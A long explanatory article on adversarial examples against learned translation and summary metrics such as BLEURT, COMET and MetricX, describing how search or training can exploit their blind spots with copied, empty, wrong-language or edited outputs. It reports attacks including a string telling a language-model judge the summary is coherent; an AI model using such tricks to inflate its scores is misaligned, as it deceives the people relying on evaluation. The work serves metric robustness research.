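# Adversarial examples against learned text-quality metrics such as BLEURT and COMET

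## How learned metrics score a text, and what counts as an adversarial example

A learned metric is a neural network that takes a machine-written text and predicts the rating a person would give it. Most work on these metrics concerns machine translation, where a sentence has many acceptable translations and human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. The two best-known families are BLEURT, from Google, and COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, both dating from 2020. An adversarial example against a learned metric is, roughly, a text that the metric scores highly but people or other metrics score low. Such texts matter mainly because developers use metrics to choose which of several outputs a user sees and to train translation models, as well as to compare finished systems. The first two uses search for whatever text the metric scores highest, which may be an adversarial example.

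### From counting words to predicting ratings

Older metrics compare an output with a reference, a human translation of the same source, and count what the two have in common. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts shared runs of words, usually up to four words long, and penalizes outputs that are too short. chrF does much the same with runs of characters. These lexical metrics take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they compare only the wording of sentences, not their meaning.

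Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, use the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" as an illustration, with the reference "We don't speak Italian." Suppose one system outputs "We don't speak Spanish" and another "None of us speaks Italian". Not counting the full stop, the first output shares three of its four words with the reference, two of its three word pairs and one of its two three-word sequences. The second shares one of its five words and no pairs, since "speaks" does not match "speak". BLEU therefore gives a higher score to the translation that names the wrong language. According to Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, this failure to recognize rewording does the most harm when the systems being compared are about equally good, which is when a metric is most needed.

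Researchers test metrics at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that judge them. One common test takes pairs of translations of the same source that people rated differently, and checks whether the metric puts them in the same order. With C pairs in the right order and D pairs in the wrong order or tied, the agreement is

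τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) measured a τ of 0.248 for BLEU, 0.321 for chrF and 0.427 for their best model on pairs of English–German translations from WMT 2019. A τ of 0.427 means that the metric orders about 71% of the pairs correctly, compared with 62% for BLEU and 50% for random guessing.

The advantage has not held everywhere. In WMT's 2025 round, across the 14 language pairs that had references, Lavie and colleagues found chrF slightly ahead of COMET's 2022 model on single passages (0.554 against 0.539, on a different accuracy measure) and well ahead at ranking whole systems (0.789 against 0.709). They suspect that the harder and longer source texts and the wider choice of languages are responsible, but leave the cause open. Part of the explanation involves optimisation, which is discussed below.

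### Inside BLEURT and COMET

BLEURT builds on BERT, a language model that learned from raw text by filling in missing words. BERT reads the reference and the output together, as one sequence, so the representation of each word can depend on the words of both sentences. It also returns a vector v for a special marker that stands for the pair as a whole. A single linear layer turns that vector into the score:

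ŷ = Wv + b

Training adjusts W, b and all of BERT's weights to reduce the average squared difference between ŷ and the human rating across the rated examples.

Human-rated examples are scarce, and Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 for the 2017 WMT test. Before training BLEURT on these ratings, they therefore trained it on synthetic data that no person had rated. They started with 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, by translating sentences into another language and back, and by deleting words at random. BLEURT learned to predict several automatic signals for each pair of original and altered sentences: the BLEU score and those of two similar metrics, whether one sentence logically entails the other, how probable a translation model finds one as a round-trip paraphrase of the other, and which method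 produced the alteration. On the 2017 data, this extra stage raised the average τ from 0.598 to 0.625, compared with 0.324 for a sentence-level version of BLEU. Training BLEURT to predict BLEU scores slightly hurt its performance.

COMET differs in two respects. It takes the source sentence as well as the reference, and it encodes the three texts separately. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, converts each text into one vector per word. COMET blends the vectors from the model's different layers with learned weights and averages them over the words, which leaves one vector for the source (s), one for the output (h, for hypothesis) and one for the reference (r). It then joins six pieces end to end:

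h, r, h ⊙ s, h ⊙ r, |h − s|, |h − r|

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. For example, if h is (0.9, 0.2) and r is (0.8, 0.3), then h ⊙ r is (0.72, 0.06) and |h − r| is (0.1, 0.1); real vectors have hundreds of entries. A small feed-forward network takes the joined vector as input and produces the score, and training again minimises the squared error against human ratings. The joined vector does not include the source vector on its own. When Rei and colleagues added it to one of their models, the score improved in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those 8.

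They also tried a second design, which learns to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one. This model produced the figure of 0.427 above. The widely used COMET models instead predict a rating directly. Two of them, COMET-20 (released as wmt20-comet-da) and COMET-22 (wmt22-comet-da), recur in the literature on adversarial examples.

COMET encodes the output and the reference separately and then compares a summary of each, so it never directly compares their individual words. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) compares COMET-22 with UniTE, a metric that reads its inputs jointly as BLEURT does, by examining which words of a bad translation drove each score. On Chinese–English translations with serious errors deliberately added, the explanations for COMET were worse than those for UniTE at locating wrong numbers, wrong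 names and lost negations. The paper suggests that separate encoding is the cause but does not isolate its effect.

A metric that works without a reference is called a reference-free or quality estimation (QE) metric. COMET-QE (wmt20-comet-qe-da-v2) is the reference-free version of COMET-20. Its 2022 successor, COMETKiwi, encodes the source and the output jointly, much as BLEURT does with the reference and the output. A QE metric is very useful in practice because it can score a translation as soon as a system produces it, with no need for a human translation. But without a reference, the metric has no example of a correct answer in the target language. *The Inside Story* gives some reason to think that this loss is serious. The best explanations of COMET-22's scores needed no information from the source, which suggests that the reference-based model relies mostly on the reference.

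Newer metrics start from larger language models but still fit a pretrained network to past ratings. For example, Google's MetricX-25 builds on the open model Gemma 3 (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*).

### The ratings that metrics learn from

Most of the training data and most of the tests come from two kinds of human rating. In one, direct assessment, a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), researchers and translators at WMT 2020 compared translations out of English with the source, while crowd workers compared translations into English with a reference. WMT also published scores standardised for each rater, because some raters are stricter than others.

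In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark errors instead of giving an overall score. In the version of Freitag and colleagues, professional translators read the whole document, mark up to five errors per segment, and give each a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. The total therefore runs from 0 (perfect) to 25, and a segment's final score is the average across raters. "We don't speak Spanish" would score 5 if the rater marked the wrong language as a major error. A passage with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced quotation mark would score 7.1. Lower is better in this version, but the sign varies between publications. WMT (2025) subtracts the same points from zero, so higher is better there.

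Human rankings of translations depend on the rating protocol. When Freitag and colleagues re-rated the 2020 English–German outputs with MQM, all three human translations ranked above every machine translation. WMT's direct assessments had ranked one of those human translations last of ten. For translations into English, some automatic metrics agreed with MQM better than the crowd workers' scores did. Yet *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that direct assessments remain the most plentiful training data for learned metrics. COMET-22 was trained on them.

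MQM ratings are also noisy. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between MQM raters of about 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, which is still better than the alternatives. WMT has since moved most of its rating to a hybrid method, in which raters first mark the errors and then set a score from 0 to 100. In the 2026 version, raters see three outputs side by side (WMT, 2026).

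### Ranking, choosing and rewarding

Metrics were originally used to rank systems. The metric scores every segment of a test set, those scores are averaged into a system-level score, and the system with the best average ranks first. Gowda (2026) names COMET and MetricX as the official quality metrics of a 2026 WMT shared task. In this use, the metric is applied to finished translations and does not influence their content.

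That changes once the metric chooses among candidates. A translation model defines a probability for every possible output, and one can sample from it as often as one likes. Greedy decoding, the usual baseline, ignores this and takes the most probable next word at each step. The alternative is to sample a set C of N candidates for the source x and let a metric pick. With a reference-free metric, the procedure is QE reranking:

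choose the y in C with the highest QE(x, y)

A reference-based metric u(y, y′) needs a reference y′, and at translation time there is none. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets round this by letting the candidates serve as references for one another:

choose the y in C with the highest average (1/N) Σ u(y, y′), where y′ runs over all of C

If the samples represent the range of plausible translations, the average estimates how well y would score against a reference drawn from that range. The winner is the candidate closest to the consensus. (With COMET as u, the source enters the score too, so the consensus is not quite pure.)

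For an example, take three candidates for the Italian sentence. All the scores are invented.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | MBR average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: We don't speak Italian. | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| B: We do not speak Italian. | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C: We don't speak Spanish. | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

MBR decoding picks A because A is the most similar to the other two. QE reranking picks C because the invented QE metric scores it too highly and the procedure doesn't compare C with the other samples. Comparing samples doesn't protect MBR decoding when most of them contain the same error, or when u itself scores C too highly against every pseudo-reference.

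For N candidates, QE reranking needs N calls to the metric, while MBR decoding needs N². In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) sampled 1,024 candidates per sentence, using COMET-22 for MBR decoding and COMETKiwi for reranking. Reranking that many candidates takes 1,024 scores per sentence, and full MBR decoding takes more than a million. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) proposed a compromise in which reranking first narrows the candidates to a few and MBR decoding then chooses among them.

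The third use of the score is as a reward in training. The developer adjusts the translation model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable, so the metric affects every later translation, including those that nobody scores.

### A definition of adversarial examples

Once a metric does the choosing, its own score can no longer show whether the choice was good. The usual remedy is to consult a second evaluator. Call the metric that the search tries to raise the optimised metric, O, and a metric that takes no part in the search the held-out metric, H. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, turned the comparison into a definition, for use with a genetic search that recombines and mutates translations. Start from an original translation and produce a new text for the same source. The new text is an adversarial example against O if both of these hold:

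O(new) > O(original) + m_o

H(new) < H(original) − m_h

The margins m_o and m_h are small positive numbers that exclude trivial score changes. Jon and Bojar set both to 0.001. From here on, "disagreement" means this same pattern of O rising while H falls, and a human rating can replace H.

Suppose the original is candidate A, with O = 0.81 and H = 0.88, and both margins are 0.02. These scores are also invented.

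| New text | O | H | Change in O | Change in H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We don't speak Spanish. | 0.84 | 0.52 | +0.03 | −0.36 | adversarial example |
| We don't speak any Italian. | 0.84 | 0.87 | +0.03 | −0.01 | fall in H within the margin |
| We didn't speak Italian. | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.01 | −0.18 | missed error |
| None of us speaks Italian. | 0.62 | 0.87 | −0.19 | −0.01 | sound text over-penalised |

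The last two rows show faults that are easily confused with adversarial examples. In "We didn't speak Italian" the tense is wrong, but O hardly changes. The metric has missed an error, and *The Inside Story* suggests that COMET is prone to missing errors in numbers, names and negations. Such a metric steers a search neither towards the error nor away from it. "None of us speaks Italian" is a fair translation, but O falls. BLEU penalises any output worded differently from the reference, and a poor reference makes this worse. Lavie and colleagues found that chrF's system-level correlation with human ratings was 0.152 lower on language pairs with weak references than on those with strong ones, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. This fault makes a search reject some good candidates. An adversarial example is worse than either fault for anyone who optimises, because the score improves as the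 text deteriorates, and a harder search makes the damage more likely.

This definition does not limit how far the new text may stray from the original, so a count of adversarial examples can include both single-word changes and completely unrelated sentences. The count also does not show how bad the new texts are, since with margins of 0.001 a slight drop in H counts as much as a large one. How strict a margin is depends on the metric's scale. In Jon and Bojar's experiments, the same baseline translations scored about 0.71 on BLEURT and 0.04 on one of the COMET models, so a fixed margin is far stricter for the COMET model.

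The largest uncertainty is in H, the held-out evaluator. If H is wrong about the new text, the text may be counted as adversarial when it isn't. If H shares a blind spot with O, the optimised metric, both scores rise and a bad text goes undetected. Jon and Bojar acknowledge that their held-out metrics are not strictly independent of the optimised ones, because many learned metrics have similar architectures and were trained on the same WMT ratings. They hoped that using several held-out metrics would reduce the problem. Human raters avoid it, but they are expensive, which is why people wanted metrics in the first place.

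### Why a good correlation is not enough

COMET and BLEURT are trusted because their scores correlate with human ratings, but a metric can correlate well with human ratings and still give nonsense a high score. The correlation is an average over a particular collection of texts, in this case translation system outputs submitted to WMT, whereas a search for adversarial examples looks for the single highest score it can find.

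A flaw too rare to noticeably lower a metric's correlation can still decide most selections. Suppose a metric badly overrates one output in a thousand and is reliable on the rest. In a test set of 1,000 outputs compared in pairs, the overrated one appears in 0.2% of the pairs, so even if the metric got all of those wrong, τ would drop by no more than 0.004. But if 1,024 candidates are sampled for one source sentence, and each independently has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being overrated, the chance that the pool contains at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. If that candidate scores highest, QE reranking returns it. The 64% is only an illustration, because real errors cluster by sentence and their true rate is unknown.

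A search can also reach texts unlike any in the metric's training data. Zouhar and colleagues note that learned metrics train mostly on valid machine translations. COMET's training data probably contains no empty outputs paired with the zero a human rater would give them. Training minimizes squared error only on the texts in the data, so it doesn't constrain the scores of texts unlike them. Even a mild shift within ordinary translations can make a metric less accurate. Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on low-rated translations and tested it on high-rated ones, making the split steadily more extreme. Without pretraining on synthetic data, BLEURT fell below sentence-level BLEU about halfway along their scale. With it, BLEURT fell behind the simpler metrics only at the most extreme split, where 11.9% of the training records remained. Pretraining therefore adds considerable robustness, though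 this test used natural translations rather than texts built to score well.

The versions of COMET with and without a reference agree with human ratings to a similar degree on well-formed translations, but Jon and Bojar found the reference-free version much easier to fool. Metrics that correlate similarly with human ratings can therefore differ in how easily they are fooled.

A metric's correlation with human judgements can change when the test set includes optimised texts. Some translation systems in WMT's 2025 round had used automatic metrics in their training. Lavie and colleagues recomputed the system-level results using only systems that had very probably not done so, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's correlation rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of chrF, which few developers now optimise for, barely changed (0.789 to 0.786). Dropping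 systems also changes the mix of systems in other ways, and a control metric that scores the output without the source or a reference gained more than COMET-22. Still, most of the gains were in the learned metrics that developers are most likely to target, and Lavie and colleagues concluded that nobody should evaluate a system with a metric that played any part in training it.

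## Tests with copied, empty and edited texts, from 2020

The most direct way to look for an adversarial example is to write one. From 2020 onwards, several groups tested metrics on texts that no reader would accept, such as the same sentence for every item in a test set, an untranslated copy of the source, or an empty text. Most of these texts are so plainly bad that a high score is enough to show a fault in the metric, without a held-out metric or a human rater to confirm that the text is bad.

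### One sentence for a whole test set

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, searched the training data of several captioning and dialogue datasets for the single sentence that would get the highest BLEU score as the answer to every test item. For MSVD, a collection of short videos with up to 41 human captions each, the sentence was "A man is playing". Used as the caption for all 670 test videos, it scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 47.9 for the best captioning system of the time. On METEOR, a lexical metric that also accepts synonyms, it scored 23.4, close to the 24.3 of an established captioning model. On a set of everyday conversations, "Where do you want to go?" scored 10.9 on METEOR, above one neural dialogue model (9.7) and just below a stronger one (11.1).

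The trick works because common phrases match some reference for almost any input. It largely failed on CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives common phrases less weight. "A man is playing" scored 0.15, and the best system scored 0.78. The trick worked better on BERTScore, which compares a pretrained model's vectors for each word of the output and the reference. BERTScore is not a learned metric in the sense used here, because it is not trained on human ratings. On one English video dataset, it gave the repeated sentence 0.500 and a real captioning model 0.605. The sentence had been chosen for its BLEU score, so a search using BERTScore would probably have found one that scored higher.

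The experiment did not cover BLEURT or COMET, and the published scores are for captions and dialogue, not translations. Captions of short videos also resemble one another far more than news sentences do. But the repeated caption is an early, hand-picked text similar to the universal texts that later searches found automatically for learned metrics.

### Untranslated copies

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, applied the approach to learned metrics for translation. They took German–English test data from WMT 2021, with 1,000 segments and two human translations of each. They used one translation as the reference and the other as the output to score, then damaged the output and scored it again. A metric failed a test if its average score for the damaged set was no lower than for the intact one.

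The copy-source test used the German source itself as the "translation." A reference-free version of COMET, which He and colleagues label COMET-QE, failed because it scored the copies higher on average (0.126) than the human translations (0.114). It also failed on 100 paragraphs from TED talks, translated from Chinese. Reference-based COMET passed easily.

| Test | Metric | Human translation | Damaged text |
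|---|---|---|---|
| Copied source, WMT | COMET-QE | 0.114 | 0.126 |
| Copied source, TED talks | COMET-QE | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| Copied source, WMT | COMET | 0.531 | −0.079 |
| Last four words repeated 10 times, WMT | BLEURT | 0.716 | 0.666 |
| Last four words repeated 30 times, WMT | BLEURT | 0.716 | 0.689 |

He and colleagues attribute the failure to the multilingual encoder. Such a model gives similar vectors to texts with the same meaning in different languages, and no text matches the meaning of the source better than the source itself. The metric doesn't check which language the output is in. Copying the source raises COMET-QE, the optimised metric, by 0.012 and lowers COMET, the held-out metric, by 0.610, which is the pattern of disagreement defined earlier. These are averages over a dataset, so they don't show how often the copy scored higher than the translation. The safest reading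 is that COMET-QE hardly distinguished between the two. That is a problem for QE reranking, where a single untranslated candidate in the pool might be selected.

BLEURT passed the repetition test, but ten extra copies of the last four words lowered its score by 0.050 and thirty copies by only 0.027, although the text had become much worse. A search that could keep adding copies would therefore recover some of the lost score. COMET-QE also had trouble with omissions. On texts longer than the mostly single-sentence WMT segments, its score did not fall steadily as more of the ending was removed. All the metrics passed that test on WMT, perhaps because its two human translations are so alike that a missing piece stands out.

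### Strings that fool summary metrics

Metrics for summaries were easier to fool, and some of the attacks need no knowledge of the document. UniEval, one such metric, scores a text by the probability that a language model answers "yes" to a question such as whether the text is a coherent summary of a document. He et al. replaced the summary with a text that begins "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary". This text averaged 0.905, higher than the 0.864 average for summaries written by people. ROUGE-L, a lexical metric common in summarization, fell from 0.286 to 0.126 after the replacement, so a second metric that takes little compute would have exposed the attack.

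Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, used an even shorter text, a single full stop. As a summary of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it averaged about 0.892 on BERTScore with default settings, higher than any real summarizer in their comparison. The real summarizers' scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.864 for the weakest to 0.889 for the best, SimCLS.

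A full stop scores zero on ROUGE, so Mu and Lim built a longer string to score well on both kinds of metric. The first part is a block of punctuation and control characters that a genetic algorithm evolved to score well on BERTScore. Fitting the block to fewer than ten ordinary sentences was usually enough to make it score well against almost any other. The second part consists of broken phrases from the article, chosen by a small model that predicts which words the reference summary will contain. The model behind BERTScore processes at most 512 tokens, so if the block is longer than that, the broken phrases don't affect the BERTScore result. ROUGE ignores the block's characters and counts only the words.

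The resulting string is unreadable, yet one version scored 48.2 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, while SimCLS scored 46.7. The attack's average rank across ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore was second only to that of SimCLS. Combining the metrics gave little protection because Mu and Lim had designed the string to score well on all of them. They left BLEURT for later work and did not test COMET.

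### Empty, random and shuffled output

Zouhar and colleagues ran the closest equivalent test on COMET. They replaced the output of one online translation system at WMT 2023 with three kinds of worthless text. The first was an empty string. The second was a fluent, human-written sentence in the right language, taken from a different test set and so unrelated in meaning to the source. The third was that same sentence with its words shuffled. The average scores for German, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

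| Output | COMET-22, English–German | COMET-22, German–English | COMETKiwi, English–German | COMETKiwi, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Empty | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Random sentence | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Random sentence, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

On average, all the replacements scored far below a real translation but well above zero. For translation into English, the reference-free COMETKiwi scored an empty line higher than an irrelevant sentence. For Chinese, shuffling random sentences barely changed their COMET-22 scores, which fell from 0.434 to 0.419 for English–Chinese and from 0.350 to 0.347 for Chinese–English.

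Averages can hide individual failures, so Zouhar and colleagues also counted the source sentences for which the real translation scored below an empty line. They report a usual rate of roughly 0.25% and a high of 1.45% (8 of 550 sentences) for COMETKiwi on German–English. Their counts for eight language pairs add up to 21 of 12,861 sentences for COMET-22 and 25 for COMETKiwi, about 0.2% each. These percentages describe one system's translations, some of which may have been terrible and deserved a very low score, so they don't show how often an empty line scores like a good translation. Zouhar and colleagues give no such count for random or shuffled sentences. In reranking, an empty candidate would have to outscore every other candidate, so on these figures it should seldom win.

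Text in the wrong language is a more serious problem. When Zouhar and colleagues submitted the system's Ukrainian output as if it were Russian, the average COMET-22 score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. Chinese output in place of Russian scored 0.536, which was still higher than the 0.463 for Russian sentences chosen at random. A reference in the right language thus does not solve the problem that He and colleagues saw in the reference-free model, since the penalty is large for distant languages but small for close ones.

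Zouhar and colleagues also deliberately built a weakness into a COMET model by training it on translations that each began with the year of their WMT round. Human ratings happened to be higher in 2021 than in 2019. When the researchers put "2021" instead of "2019" in front of every test translation, the average score rose from 0.737 to 0.749, though the translations themselves were unchanged. Normal COMET input has no year labels, but the experiment shows that the training method can pick up features that go along with high ratings. The researchers suspect that subject area or style could have the same effect.

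### Edits that lower the score too much

All these tests check whether a metric scores bad text too highly. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, tested for the opposite error and found that metrics often penalize small edits more than people do. They took about 19,000 German–English outputs from WMT 2012, 2017 and 2022 systems and attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET-20 with four automatic methods. The first replaces, inserts or merges words by masking text and having a language model fill the gaps. The second swaps words for others with similar vectors, the third deletes words, and the fourth introduces typing errors by swapping, changing, adding or removing characters.

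Attacks on text classifiers usually require the edited text to keep its meaning, and use a second model to check this. Huang and Baldwin dropped the requirement because the second model would do much the same job as the metrics under attack and could make the same mistakes. Instead, the edit had to lower the metric's score by more than one standard deviation, and could raise the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under the language model GPT-2, by no more than 10. They searched for edits that met both conditions with as few changes as possible.

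Gap-filling found a qualifying edit for 98% or more of the outputs against BERTScore and BLEURT, but for only about 20% against COMET. Deleting words worked best against COMET, at 50 to 53%. Typing errors qualified in 7 to 18% of cases. These figures are search success rates, not error rates, because many of the edits damaged the sentence and deserved a lower score.

To separate the two cases, ten fluent English speakers rated how well the original and the edited version preserved the meaning of the reference. They saw both versions side by side with the edited words highlighted, which Huang and Baldwin expected to make them exaggerate the difference. After quality checks, 2,800 pairs had at least three ratings each. When one edit changed "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole", COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95. The metric's score fell significantly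 more than the human rating in 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and attack.

The experiment's design partly explains that result. Huang and Baldwin kept only edits that had caused a large drop in the metric, and even an unbiased but noisy metric would look too harsh on edits selected this way. The experiment therefore shows that over-penalised edits are easy to find, but it is still unknown how often the metrics over-penalise ordinary errors.

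The problem was clearest on the better translations from 2022, where the two attacks that replace words reduced the correlation with human ratings by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. Huang and Baldwin suggest that the metrics, trained on data from earlier years, do not generalize to good translations with small changes. This matters when a metric is used to select among candidates from a strong translation model, since these are mostly good and differ in small ways. An attack that only lowers scores cannot reveal overrated texts, so a metric that over-penalises some sentences may well overrate others.

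### Which checks catch which faults

Several of the crude faults have simple remedies outside the metric. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to zero when the output is empty or when a language identification program finds that it is in the wrong language. Mu and Lim suggest looking for long runs of characters that are neither letters nor digits, and He and colleagues suggest rejecting outputs that are too similar to the source.

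| Fault | Check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | Score it as zero | A single full stop |
| Untranslated copy or wrong language | Language identification, comparison with the source | Short texts and closely related languages |
| Scrambled characters | Search for runs of symbols | Broken phrases made of real words |
| Random or shuffled sentences | Low BLEU or chrF score | Sentences that reuse the reference's words |
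| One sentence for every source | Count repeated outputs | Many variants of the same sentence |

The checks work well only against the faults they were written for. BERTScore gives an empty string a score of zero, but it gave a full stop 0.892. Grammar checks give even less clear results. When Mu and Lim compared the grammatical relations in each summary with those in the reference, their unreadable string scored 0.168, higher than two of the six real summarizers (0.131 and 0.145).

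### Metrics from 2024 and 2025

Newer metrics still have these problems. In *MSLC24*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024) paired empty outputs with real sources and references. In English–German, XCOMET, a later COMET model that also marks errors, and Google's MetricX-24 gave the empty outputs middling to high scores. When the source and reference were empty but the output was not, MetricX-24 scored some outputs above every real news translation submitted to WMT that year. GEMBA-ESA mostly gave its lowest score but sometimes its highest. Such faults can affect real decisions, because that year's WMT organizers used two learned metrics, from the MetricX and COMETKiwi families, to decide which systems human raters would see.

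A year later, *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) repeated the exercise for Japanese–Chinese. MetricX-25 still gave empty outputs scores around the middle of its range, and higher scores where the missing text was short. The paper also compared an output entirely in English with one that mixed English and Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the English text higher in 16 of 18 cases and COMETKiwi in 17, though the required language was Chinese. COMET-22 and the other older reference-based metrics scored the mixed text higher every time, as did mr7.2.1, a prompted language model that works without a reference. How to rate mixed text is debatable, and 18 segments from one language pair is a small sample, but a metric that takes the target language into account would be unlikely to score a text with no Chinese higher.

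The most striking failure involved real system output, from an early, barely trained version of a translation model that Knowles and colleagues had saved. The output was almost entirely nonsense, but UvA-MT, a reference-free metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the translation, scored it about as highly as output from the good systems in the 2025 competition. Such a metric would be a poor reward early in training, when most outputs are bad. WMT's *Task description* for 2026 again invites test sets designed to break metrics and lists the 2025 test set as an example. It is not yet clear whether the metrics entered in 2026 do better.

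### Faults that nobody thought to test

Larger test sets have revealed more kinds of fault. ACES, from 2022, covers 68 kinds of translation error across many language pairs, and Knowles and colleagues note that its results also showed reference-free metrics to be weak on text in the wrong language. DEMETR, from the same year, pairs translations with copies that contain one deliberate error. Such sets can show that a metric misses a particular kind of error, but not how often a search would run into it, and a metric that passes every existing test may fail a new one. BLEU passed all the translation tests of He and colleagues, although it agrees with human ratings less well than the metrics that failed some of the tests.

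One of their tests replaced random words of a human translation, one after another, with plausible words from a language model. The model was not given the source, so the text stayed fluent while its meaning drifted. Rules that check for empty strings or the wrong language cannot catch such a text. COMET-QE was the only metric to fail this test on WMT data. Its score rose by 3% when "A security service monitors the curfew" became "The security force enforced the laws", and by 19% for another sentence that lost its original meaning.

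He and colleagues then had a program choose the edits as well. Starting from a human translation, it tried deleting or replacing each word in turn, kept whichever change left BERTScore highest, and repeated this until it had altered a set share of the text. BERTScore barely fell, while several other metrics fell sharply. The successful edits included changing "seven" to "eight" and "he" to "they", neither of which the team had thought to include in its own tests. But when the team turned such edits into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, the effect largely disappeared. An edit that barely lowered BERTScore in one sentence lowered it more in another, so even a long fixed list of errors would not have predicted where the metric fails.

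## Translation candidates that expose blind spots in COMET, 2022

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) probed COMET with errors made by a translation model rather than errors devised by testers. They sampled many translations of each sentence, used MBR decoding with COMET to choose one, and looked for errors that were more common in the chosen translations than in those produced by other methods. Wrong numbers and names stood out among these errors.

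### Using COMET to choose among 100 samples

Amrhein and Sennrich trained two ordinary translation models, German to English and English to German, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. They tested them on WMT 2021 news, using 1,000 German and 1,002 English sentences, each with at least two human translations. For every sentence they sampled 100 translations and ran MBR decoding on them with each of four metrics, which were BLEU, chrF++ (chrF with word matches added), COMET-20, and COMET-MQM (wmt21-comet-mqm), a 2021 model trained to predict MQM scores. They compared the results with beam search, which uses no metric but extends several of the most probable partial translations in parallel and keeps the most probable complete one.

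Reading the chosen translations revealed errors in numbers and names. One German sentence was "Schon drei Jahre nach der Gründung verließ Green die Band 1970", which a human translated as "Green left the band three years after it was formed, in 1970." With chrF++, MBR decoding chose the clumsy but correct "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." With COMET, it chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980", which has the wrong year. In another sentence, the translation chosen with COMET changed the name of the Algerian president from Tebboune to "Tebboene". In several such cases, most of the 100 samples had the right number or name, so the error did not come from samples agreeing on a wrong one.

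To measure such errors, Amrhein and Sennrich automatically extracted the numbers from each source and translation and computed an F1 score. The score combines the share of the source's numbers that appear in the translation with the share of the translation's numbers that appear in the source, and a perfect match scores 100. For names, they used a recognition program to find people's names in the translation and the human reference.

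| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET-20 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET-MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

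The program matches numbers crudely. It counts an error even when a translator correctly turns "3 pm" into "15:00", which is why even human translations score below 100. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked by hand all the number errors the program flagged in the MBR outputs. About 3% of all numbers were false alarms, whichever metric was used to choose the translations. The rate of genuine errors was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with COMET-20 and 16.6% with COMET-MQM.

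The evidence on names is weaker. COMET-20 did about as well as BLEU from German to English, and Amrhein and Sennrich report no similar manual check. Simple rules for finding name errors can be unreliable. One that flagged source names missing from the translation had a precision of only 18% over 3,952 cases in tests reported by *REBEAL* (2026). But false alarms should affect all the metrics about equally, and from English to German COMET-20 trailed both lexical metrics by about 8 points.

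MBR decoding also uses COMET in a way it was not trained for, comparing machine translations with each other instead of with a human reference. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the selection using the two human translations as references instead of the sampled pseudo-references. COMET-MQM's number scores rose to 91.4 and 86.0, so the pseudo-references caused much of its poor result. COMET-20's scores hardly changed (90.8 and 88.8), so its weakness with numbers must have another cause.

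### Changing one word at a time

To measure this weakness, Amrhein and Sennrich added the human reference to the candidates, along with copies of it, each with one deliberate change. The 100 samples still served as pseudo-references, so any difference in average score was due to the change. They added, deleted or replaced one digit in a number, or replaced the whole number. They did the same with the letters of names and, for comparison, of randomly chosen nouns. In the sentence about Green, for example, "1970" might become "190" or "1980", and "band" might become "bank".

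| Changed word | Fall in COMET-20 | Fall in BLEU | Fall in chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 1.69 | 1.32 |
| Name | 0.068 | 1.70 | 2.31 |
| Random noun | 0.232 | 1.05 | 1.41 |

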